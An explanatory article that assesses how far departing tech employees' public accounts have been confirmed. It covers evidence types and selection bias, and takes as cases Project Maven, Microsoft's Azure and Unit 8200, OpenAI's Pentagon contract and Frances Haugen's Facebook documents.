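# How reliable departing tech employees' public accounts have been about company practices

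## What departing employees claim and how their claims can be checked

A departing account is a public statement about a technology company's conduct by someone who is leaving or has left it, including through dismissal. These accounts cover subjects ranging from military contracts to content moderation and the testing of AI systems. Outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside a private company. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most public information about AI developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, and that employees disclose such information only in exceptional circumstances.

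Insiders can still be wrong. They may have seen only a small part of a large organization, and they may misremember a date or resent a former manager. The company also has its own reasons to dispute what they say. How much weight an account deserves depends on exactly what the speaker claims and what evidence emerges later.

Contracts also limit what departing employees may say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even with true or public information. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the AI company OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Vested equity is company shares, or share-like units, that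 an employee has already earned.

### Kinds of account

A resignation letter, or the public post that often replaces it, is usually short and focuses more on one person's reasons for leaving than on events. Kokotajlo's stated reason for leaving his company, quoted in Quartz, was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" once AI became much more capable. Company records could not confirm or refute whether someone had lost confidence.

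The wording of an open letter has to suit everyone who signs it. In June 2024, thirteen people from leading AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter about the difficulty of speaking out. Six signed anonymously. Five still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the letter is only partly an account by departing employees.

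Leaked documents were written by people other than the leaker, so readers can judge them without relying on the leaker's honesty, although the leaker still chooses which ones to pass on. Interviews and memoirs provide more narrative but leave more room for error. Interviewers can press for details, but memoirists often write from memory years later.

Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, told the *Guardian* in 2018 about a scheme to harvest about 50 million Facebook profiles and aim political advertising at their owners. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal counts him among the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements. Wylie had inside knowledge of Cambridge Analytica but not of Facebook's internal decisions. Readers of any such account need to check which company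 the speaker saw from the inside.

A legally protected report goes to an authority, and the public may learn of it only if a lawsuit follows. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing in an organization. To be protected, an employee generally must report a qualifying subject through the prescribed channel. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, submitted a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. Meta fired him in February 2025, under what he calls the guise of "poor performance", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

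Many concerns about technology companies fall outside these protections. Most whistleblower statutes cover violations of law, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company may break no law when it releases an AI model in breach of its own safety policy. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues described US coverage as a patchwork. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers safety disclosures only if the danger is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Legislators also narrowed the group of eligible workers through late amendments, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). In September 2026, however, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices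 through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

One person may use several of these forms, and a claim that the same person repeats still has only one source. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the 2024 open letter and testified before a US Senate subcommittee three months later.

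### Practice claims, judgment claims and forecasts

A former employee might write, "They skipped the March review because only the launch mattered, and someone will get hurt." This sentence combines three claims that need different evidence.

A practice claim is a statement that a company did or does a specific thing, which records or witnesses could confirm or contradict. An example is "They skipped the March review," which could be checked against minutes, calendar entries and the reviewers' recollections.

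"Because only the launch mattered" is a judgment claim, meaning one about motives, priorities or culture. An email telling staff to drop the review and meet the launch date would support it, but "only" would still be open to dispute, since a manager may want a launch and also believe the previous review was good enough.

"Someone will get hurt" is a forecast of what the company's conduct will lead to, so present records can't confirm or refute it. It names no victim, type of harm or date, so a year in which no one was hurt would not refute it either. If someone were injured, the forecast would have come true, but that would not show that the missing review would have prevented the injury.

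American courts also distinguish opinions from statements of fact. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves mistaken. But the Court added that anyone who states an opinion asserts at least one fact, that they hold it. An opinion may also contain "embedded statements of fact". A chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions are the sharpest on the market "because we use a patented technology" has also asserted that the company uses one.

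A claim phrased as an opinion can still be factual. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a defamation case about a newspaper column, the U.S. Supreme Court held that putting "in my opinion" before "Jones is a liar" does not remove the factual accusation. Forecasts resemble what federal securities law defines as "forward-looking statements," which include revenue projections and management's plans for future operations.

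Real accounts mix the three kinds of claim, as the invented sentence does. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told the senators that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. That is a claim about practice, and someone could check it against security records from the period. He also said that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". That is a judgment, but "repeatedly" implies several occasions, and someone could ask for a list of them. His belief in "a real risk" that OpenAI would miss dangerous capabilities in future systems is a forecast. Because he predicted only a risk, the forecast would fit whether OpenAI missed such a capability or was lucky enough not to.

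### What each kind of check can show

Internal documents can help check a claim because people wrote them before there was a public dispute to win. If the minutes of the March review exist, with a date and a list of those present, they are strong evidence against the former employee's first claim. Missing minutes are weaker evidence for the claim, because staff may have held the review without recording it. A document may also reflect only one person's view. The pension funds that sued Omnicare cited a warning from one of the company's own lawyers that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. Such a warning shows that someone raised the concern, but not that the contract broke the law.

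A company's admission is strong evidence because it usually runs against the company's interest, but lawyers tend to word admissions narrowly, and an admission confirms only what its wording covers. A reversal is harder to interpret. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook first defended the categories and three months later removed them for housing, credit and employment advertisements, Katyal writes, "ostensibly due to antidiscrimination concerns". The removal confirms that the categories had existed, but Facebook could have acted on principle or because of legal risk or bad press.

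Official inquiries can often compel a company to produce documents and witnesses, which journalists cannot do. But an agency whose mandate is to enforce a particular statute may find no violation and close the case even though the company did what the employee described. Opening an inquiry proves even less. Wylie's account prompted several federal inquiries, which shows only that officials took it seriously enough to investigate.

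Witnesses who testify under oath can be punished for lying and, in court, questioned by the other side. Their testimony also creates a record that others can compare with later statements. In *Milkovich*, a columnist had implied that a wrestling coach lied under oath, and the justices thought the charge could be proved, in part by comparing the coach's testimony before an athletic board with his later testimony in court. But sworn witnesses can still misremember, may have seen only part of what happened, and may be stating opinions. Testimony is useful as a check mainly when it comes from someone other than the person who made the claim.

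Independent measurement means that outsiders test the product themselves, without relying on the employee or the company. It suits claims about what a system does, but it cannot establish whether a meeting was cancelled or what someone's motive was. The company may also have changed the product since the employee left. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk bans or legal action.

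### Settlements, dismissals and denials

Three common endings to a dispute look like answers and leave the truth of the claim open.

Parties settle for many reasons, including cost, delay and the risk of losing. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) acknowledges that the agency gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact when it settles, and that it usually does not require the other side to admit anything. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the same point in a 2014 ruling on a settlement with Citigroup: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism" (quoted in The D&O Diary's *Second Circuit Vacates Judge Rakoff's Rejection of SEC's Citigroup Settlement*, 2014).

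A company's statements after settling with the SEC are no better guide to whether the allegations are true. From 1972 until May 2026, the agency would settle a case with a sanction only if the other party promised not to deny the allegations publicly, so a company's silence in those years may reflect the settlement terms. The agency has since dropped that condition, and a company can now settle, dispute the allegations the same day and explain that it only wanted to avoid the cost of litigation, as an article in the National Law Review notes. The allegations themselves are still some evidence, because the SEC brings a case only after an investigation has pointed to a violation.

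A US judge can dismiss a lawsuit without deciding whether the plaintiff's account is true. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, at the earliest stage of a civil case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, a standard that the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona set out in *Amobi v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2011). In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed Baig's retaliation suit because he had not adequately alleged that he reported the kinds of violation covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law. She dismissed it without prejudice, meaning that he could try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She did not decide whether WhatsApp's security was as poor as he said.

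In a second WhatsApp case, users sued Meta based on claims from unnamed whistleblowers, who allegedly said that employees could get access to private messages by sending an engineer a request. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in July 2026 because the complaint gave no facts to suggest that the whistleblowers had firsthand knowledge or another reliable basis for their claims, Courthouse News Service reported in *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy*. She also refused Meta's request for sanctions against the plaintiffs, finding that Meta's evidence did not "conclusively preclude the possibility" that the allegations were true.

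WhatsApp's spokesperson called the suit "a complete work of fiction" and said that any claim that messages are not encrypted is false. Such a denial is a claim about company practices from an interested party, so it needs checking as much as the accusation does. It also needs to be compared with the accusation, because the plaintiffs had alleged that employees could access the messages, which is not quite the same as alleging that the messages are not encrypted.

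When companies deny a former employee's account, they often offer another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies. Even if her account of the firing were proven, it would not show whether she was right about the product.

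### Four verdicts, and the trouble with famous cases

Later evidence can leave a claim confirmed, partly confirmed, contradicted or unresolved. A claim is confirmed when documents, an admission or other witnesses support its substance. Suppose a former employee says the company skipped its March review. The claim is confirmed if the company's own calendar shows that a manager cancelled the review and nobody rescheduled it, partly confirmed if the reviewers met in March but left out half of the usual tests, and contradicted if signed minutes show a full review on March 12. It is unresolved if no record has surfaced, or if the only later events are a denial, a settlement or an early dismissal.

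Each verdict applies to a single claim, not to the person who made it. The same former employee may be right about the review and wrong about who cancelled it. A claim rated "contradicted" may also have been made honestly. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution available, unaware that a competitor released a better one a month earlier. Forecasts mostly stay unresolved, and judgment claims are seldom more than partially confirmed.

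The share of well-known claims that have been confirmed mostly reflects how claims become well known, rather than how reliable departing employees' claims are overall. Let *p* be the share of all departing employees' claims that are true, *a* the chance that a true claim becomes well known and *b* the chance that a false one does. The share of well-known claims that are true is then *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), which equals *p* only when *a* and *b* are the same.

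A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are true. If 5% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones become famous, the public hears 30 true claims and 4 false ones, and former employees appear to be right 88% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the public hears 6 true claims and 20 false ones, and the apparent rate falls to 23%. The real rate is 60% in both cases. Either pattern is plausible, because documents tend to make a story last, which favors true claims, but a shocking allegation can spread widely before anyone checks it. This is selection bias, in which the accounts we see differ systematically from those we don't. It begins with who decides to speak, before any claim becomes famous.

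Unresolved claims add further uncertainty, even when the list of claims is complete. If 20 of 40 claims are confirmed, 5 are contradicted and 15 are unresolved, the accuracy rate among the settled claims is 80%. The true rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 50% to 87.5%, depending on how many of the unresolved claims are accurate.

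## Defense contracts: employees' claims against contracts, leaked emails and company reviews

Technology companies sell cloud storage, software and AI models to armed forces. Since 2018, some of their employees have resigned over these deals, and others have lost their jobs after protesting against them. Company and military records could confirm or refute what these people say. Leaks and internal reviews have made public parts of the company records, which cover what the company agreed to supply and at what price. Most of the records of how the military used the products are secret.

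### Project Maven at Google

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to use AI to search drone video for objects and people. Military analysts sometimes reviewed as little as 4 percent of what the drones collected, according to the reporter Katrina Manson, who discussed her 2026 history of the project in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Google joined in September 2017 through a partner firm, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent.

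Many Google employees first heard of the work in late February 2018, and the public learned of it in March. Thousands signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it. Gizmodo (2018) reported that by May nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen employees were resigning. A signature shows that an employee objected but doesn't show that they had seen the contract. Most signers stayed at Google, so only those who resigned gave accounts as departing employees.

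The signers' main claim about Google's practices was that the company was building "a customized AI surveillance engine" to detect vehicles and other objects in wide-area drone footage, track their movements and give the results to the Department of Defense. sUAS News' *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (2018) reproduces the letter. Google answered that it supplied only open-source software and that the military could have used this software without its help.

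Internal documents confirm the signers' description and show that Google's was at best incomplete. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a work timeline that gives the initial focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". A Google team visited an Air Force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers kept working with the military to adjust it, including its user interface. Google put at least ten employees on the project, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Other leaked emails, which Quartz summarized, describe a pitch for a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building in a city and see everything associated with it.

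Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, also told staff at a company meeting that the deal was "only" for $9 million. The previous September, Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, had written to colleagues: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." According to press reports, Greene was describing the whole contract, so Black's email contradicts her figure. Nine million dollars would roughly fit a single year of Google's share, which works out to $10 million a year.

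Black gave a much larger figure in the same email, writing, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to be the revenue Google expected, but it could equally mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, of which Google would have received a share. On either reading, the sales team saw Maven as more than a minor experiment. Black tied it to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, where a contract worth $10 billion over ten years was coming up for bids.

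#### Whether the work was "non-offensive"

Google said its technology flagged images for human review, was meant to save lives and was for "non-offensive uses only". The digital-rights group EFF doubted this in 2018 after reading the public documents. It concluded that some of the people or objects the system flagged would later be hit by missiles.

Manson later interviewed the people who ran the project. She told The Verge that Google's description "is not what my reporting shows". She acknowledged that many operators wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, and that analyzing intelligence is not offensive in a narrow sense. But when she asked one source whether the project was meant to support weapon strikes, he replied, "yeah, of course".

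Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that readers may wonder whether the military gave Manson a curated view. That is less of a concern here, because her sources contradicted what the project's defenders had said in public. Their accounts contradict Google's description of Maven's purpose as "non-offensive", but it is unresolved whether Google's executives knew better when the company said it. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues that the press might take up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Her warning shows that she foresaw the publicity problem, but not what she knew about strikes.

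#### What the people who resigned said about management

The employees who left explained their reasons in an internal document, which several people described to Gizmodo, so the public knows most of these accounts only secondhand. Their complaints were largely about how Google made decisions. One said that the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Google's own statement confirms that those questions were unsettled when it signed, because a spokesperson said in February, months after the deal, that the company was still drafting policies on such uses of machine learning.

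They also said that executives had become less open with staff about controversial business. In September 2017, Li wrote that Google should publicize the deal as ordinary cloud computing and "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Black disagreed, arguing that the news would get out anyway, so Google should release it on its own terms. Both were discussing what to tell the press, not staff, but Google did not announce the deal to either group until the news broke. The employees' claim is a matter of judgment, and this evidence partly confirms it.

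A further complaint, that leaders no longer listened to objections, proved less accurate. On June 1, within weeks of the resignations, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She said this was because the backlash had been bad for the company, so the objections had an effect even if they changed nobody's mind about the work. Google then published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025.

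#### The forecasts about weapons

Greene had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". In reply, the signers predicted that the military "could easily" use the technology to assist in those tasks once Google delivered it.

This came true for Maven as a program. After Google withdrew, the software company Palantir built Maven Smart System, a display and targeting platform. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the system could help it choose targets. In 2022 the corps used it to pass Ukraine the locations of Russian forces, up to 267 in one day, and in 2026 US forces used it in the war against Iran.

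Less is documented about Google's own code. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The best-documented targeting therefore came after Google's part had ended or was ending. Nobody has publicly traced a strike to a Google detection, so the forecast is unresolved on that narrower point.

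Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding, were a separate and larger worry. More than 90 academics backed the Google employees and called for a treaty to ban such weapons, according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*. In their letter, ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, the academics also asked Google and its parent company to commit to not developing military technology.

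The campaigners' fear matched the intentions of some of the people in charge. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who approved Maven, had told her that for him AI was always about the pursuit of autonomy. She called the campaigners' concerns "well-founded".

The forecast that Maven would lead to autonomous weapons remains unresolved, although its direction looks right. The 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps of the process that leads to a strike. With Maven it kept them at two, the decision to act and the act itself, and an officer described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But a person still decides, and Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon's attempt to put Maven's algorithms on drones built to hunt Chinese ships did not go very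 well.

Supporters of Maven also make claims about what would have happened, and these are just as hard to check. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Better detection might have saved them, but Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in 2018, and no record can show how accurate they would have been by 2021 if Google had stayed.

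### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has twice investigated and published its conclusions, which makes a closer comparison possible. Employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) had protested against the company's sales to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Microsoft fired at least two of the protesters, including Vaniya Agrawal, according to Neowin's *Microsoft: There is no evidence that our tech has harmed civilians in Gaza*.

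Microsoft (2025) responded to its critics on May 15, 2025, confirming that it sold Israel's defense ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, and had given limited emergency help with efforts to rescue hostages. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported this as an acknowledgment that Microsoft had sold advanced AI to the Israeli military during the war. This admission confirms the protesters' basic claim that the company was supplying a military at war.

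The company denied the rest. It said that after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies ran. Most of what the protesters were worried about could have happened on those systems.

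On August 6 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* draws on internal Microsoft files and accounts from 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence, and dates the system to 2022.

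Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying the article raised "additional and precise allegations". On September 25 its president told staff that the company had cut off some services to a unit in the ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

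The two statements conflict less than they first appear to, because in May Microsoft was mostly discussing targeting and physical harm, and in September it was discussing surveillance. Nothing it published in September established that its technology had helped anyone choose a target, so that claim is still unresolved. But Microsoft had also said in May that it had no evidence of a breach of its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. That assurance no longer held by September, when the company had enough evidence of such surveillance to disable services, although Smith did not say that the ministry had broken the terms.

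Microsoft did not confirm everything in the article. Its investigators read financial statements, internal documents and messages, but never opened the ministry's stored files, because the company treats those as the customer's private data. They could therefore find out how much storage the ministry used and where, but not whether the files were phone calls. The undated final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the September findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft gave Israeli representatives a chance to show that their use complied with the terms, but does not include their answer. Microsoft confirmed the Guardian's claim about storage and AI services, but its evidence does not resolve the claim about the recordings, so the claim as a whole is partly confirmed.

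Departed staff deserve little credit for this. In May, Microsoft described employees' concerns as being "about media reports", which suggests that many of the protesters were repeating journalism rather than reporting what they had seen at work. The precise allegations came from documents and from people who talked to reporters. Some of the 11 sources came from the company, but the Guardian's description does not distinguish current from former employees. Smith singled out sources outside Microsoft, who "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The protesters did put pressure on Microsoft, which may explain why it reviewed its business at all before the summer.

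The first review also shows that an honest finding of "no evidence" can mean little. Investigators relied on the company's own records and staff both times, but by August someone had told them which unit to look at, what it was storing and where.

### Project Nimbus at Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus. Employees at both companies have raised objections similar to those at Microsoft, but there is no public equivalent of the Covington review to check them against.

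The Intercept has reported that Google plays down its military work with Israel, while documents from Nimbus tie the American companies to the Israeli military. The documents partly confirm a former employee's claim that Nimbus has a military side. They give less support to a claim that a particular military operation depended on Google's or Amazon's servers. Confirming that would require usage records, which the customer holds.

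After Microsoft's decision, EFF wrote again to Google and Amazon to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. It had first written the year before, but neither company had given a substantive reply, and Amazon had not acknowledged the request. Their silence is weak evidence in either direction, because a company may decline to discuss a customer whether or not the customer is doing something wrong.

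Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment, and Microsoft repeats only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competitor. If the transfer happened, Microsoft's decision changed who stored the data but did not end the storage. An employee who had already left Microsoft could not have known whether the storage had ended or moved to another company.

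### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without conditions ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon replied that it did not conduct such surveillance and already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI had secured its own contract, according to AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). The contract covered the use of OpenAI's models on the department's classified networks.

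Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics and hardware at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on March 7. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes a post in which she wrote that she was leaving on "principle". She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports that she also expressed "deep respect" for the chief executive, Sam Altman.

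News reports overstated Kalinowski's claim. AFP wrote that she had resigned over a deal to allow the technology's deployment "for war and domestic surveillance". In the passages that the agencies quoted, she objected that the announcement was "rushed without the guardrails defined", but she did not say that the contract permitted domestic surveillance. Strict limits on surveillance in the contract would therefore not refute her if OpenAI settled them after the announcement.

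Her sentence contains two claims. "Rushed" is partly a judgment, and it has some support because OpenAI reached its agreement on the same day that its rival's talks failed. But the two companies could have been negotiating in parallel for weeks, and the dates of the drafts would show whether they were. "Without the guardrails defined" is a claim about company practice, specifically about the contract's wording on the day of the announcement.

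To check it, a reader has to compare that wording with whatever OpenAI published or amended later. An amendment that added a rule on surveillance or human authorization would support Kalinowski, because it would show that the first version had left the rule out or stated it poorly, but it would not show that OpenAI had failed to discuss the matter internally. Neither her resignation nor the company's assurances can settle the point alone. Kalinowski ran robotics and consumer hardware, and the reports of her departure do not say that she took part in the negotiations or read the drafts.

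By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, according to Fortune. Unless the contract adds other limits, such a clause makes existing law the main limit on the customer. Whether existing law is sufficient is a matter of judgment, and Kalinowski wanted more deliberation on that question.

### What employees can see of military use

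Employees who build a general-purpose product may not know that the military is a customer. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that such workers do not necessarily expect to find themselves at a defense contractor. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes researching the tech industry's ties to the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 and being surprised to learn that Google had contracts with it. The writer warns that readers cannot verify the account's descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

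People who work on a contract can usually say what the company is building and for whom, as the Maven signers could, but they tend to know less about how it is used after delivery. Manson told Hendrix that no supplier can see all the ways its tools are used in a classified setting, and she wondered how much Anthropic could see of what the military did with its models.

Public records requests have not supplied the missing information. In March 2018 a reporter at The Intercept asked the Pentagon for its records on Maven, and the Pentagon withheld all of them. The Intercept (2019) reported that a senior official, Lisa Hershman, conceded in a memo that there was "value in the public release of this information" but judged the risk of harm too great.

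Outsiders have learned about military use largely from military sources. Manson spoke every Friday for a year to the Marine colonel who ran Maven, and her book came out eight years after the Google resignations. The Guardian had sources in Israeli military intelligence. The engineers who objected in 2018 were right about Maven's purpose, but they had inferred it from the customer and the product, and the people who could confirm it did not work at Google.

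## Content moderation: accounts that came with internal documents

Some people who left Facebook and Google took company files with them, and others wrote long memos that reached the press. Many of these documents concern content moderation, the work of deciding which posts stay up. Such files often establish what a company knew, but the person who leaked them may still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

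Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September, and in October she testified before a Senate panel. Facebook, which owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta later that month. The documents support her claims about prominent users, teenagers and investors to different degrees.

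### Special treatment of prominent users

Facebook had told the public that its rules applied to everyone. Haugen's documents describe a system called cross-check, which gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent people an extra review before moderators could remove them. In a 2019 internal review, employees wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Cross-check covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020.

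Facebook replied that cross-check's extra step was meant to prevent mistakes and that the company was already fixing the system's faults. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its moderation decisions, said in October 2021 that the company had not been fully forthcoming with it about cross-check.

Sworn testimony from Meta's own side later confirmed the practice and gave a reason for it. In September 2026, New Mexico took Facebook to trial on claims that it deceived consumers, mainly about privacy but also about moderation. Meta's longtime head of content policy told the jury that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*.

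Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg conceded less. He said in a recorded deposition that he was not familiar with a "whitelist" that shielded politicians from fact-checking (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Department of Justice presents Mark Zuckerberg deposition*). He also disputed that an internal list of users who got special treatment undercut Facebook's public statements, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*. These may have been different lists, so the answers don't necessarily conflict.

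Haugen's claim that Facebook treated prominent users differently is confirmed. Whether Facebook deceived the public about its moderation is less clear, because reports of the New Mexico verdict differ. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. But Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports 26 willful lies, some about hate speech and misinformation. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) also reports that the finding of liability covered content moderation. All three could be right if the jurors accepted some of the moderation allegations and rejected others. None of the three reports establishes whether the list of users given special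 treatment itself made Facebook's statements deceptive.

### Instagram's effect on teenagers

The most quoted line from Haugen's documents is a slide headline from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen told the senators that the documents proved Facebook's "profit optimizing machine is generating self-harm and self-hate". Her claim is causal, so testing it requires looking at how Facebook's researchers got their numbers.

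Facebook published two of the slide decks itself in September 2021, with critical notes on nearly every slide. According to the notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the body-image figure came from a survey of Instagram users in six countries. The survey asked six yes-or-no questions about problems they might have had in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes to at least one got follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

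Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), reports that 22% of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better and 45.5% said it had no impact. The remaining 32.5%, fewer than 50 girls, said Instagram made it worse, and they are the slide's "one in three". The respondents were not a random sample of girls or even of Instagram users, and they had to judge cause and effect for themselves.

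The other deck combined a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers with focus groups of 40 teenagers who were already struggling. The survey asked, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" and listed options including "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". It then asked those who ticked anything whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

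Those percentages came from 16 people. Facebook also noted that the researchers had left out everyone who said that none of their problems began on Instagram, which by the company's estimate roughly doubled the figures. Facebook preferred to say that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt started on Instagram, though 16 out of 2,605 is closer to 0.6%. The 1% figure makes the problem look small because its base includes the many teenagers who had no suicidal thoughts, so it measures something different from the Journal's percentages.

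A third finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from the focus groups. The slide described this reaction as "unprompted", but Facebook's notes quote a discussion guide that instructed moderators to ask how social media could "play a negative role in the life of someone with mental health struggles". The teenagers may still have named Instagram on their own, but the moderators had invited them to think about harm.

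Facebook's defense relied on the same weak data. Raychoudhury pointed out that for 11 of 12 problems, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram made it better than worse. For loneliness, the split was 51% to 13%. She wrote that the slide showed Instagram "helps many teens" who are struggling. But Facebook repeatedly warned in its notes that the method could not test cause and effect, so it could not show that Instagram either harms or helps girls.

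Outside researchers were cautious about Haugen's conclusion. In NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), psychologist Candice Odgers said that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, because they have heard adults say so. In a study of 2,100 young people, she compared their technology use with separate measures of distress and found almost no connection. Vicky Rideout surveyed a nationally representative sample and found that 43% of respondents usually felt better after using social media when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17% felt worse. She thought social media mattered more, for good and ill, to a small group of severely depressed teenagers. An average across all teenagers could easily hide an effect on a group that small.

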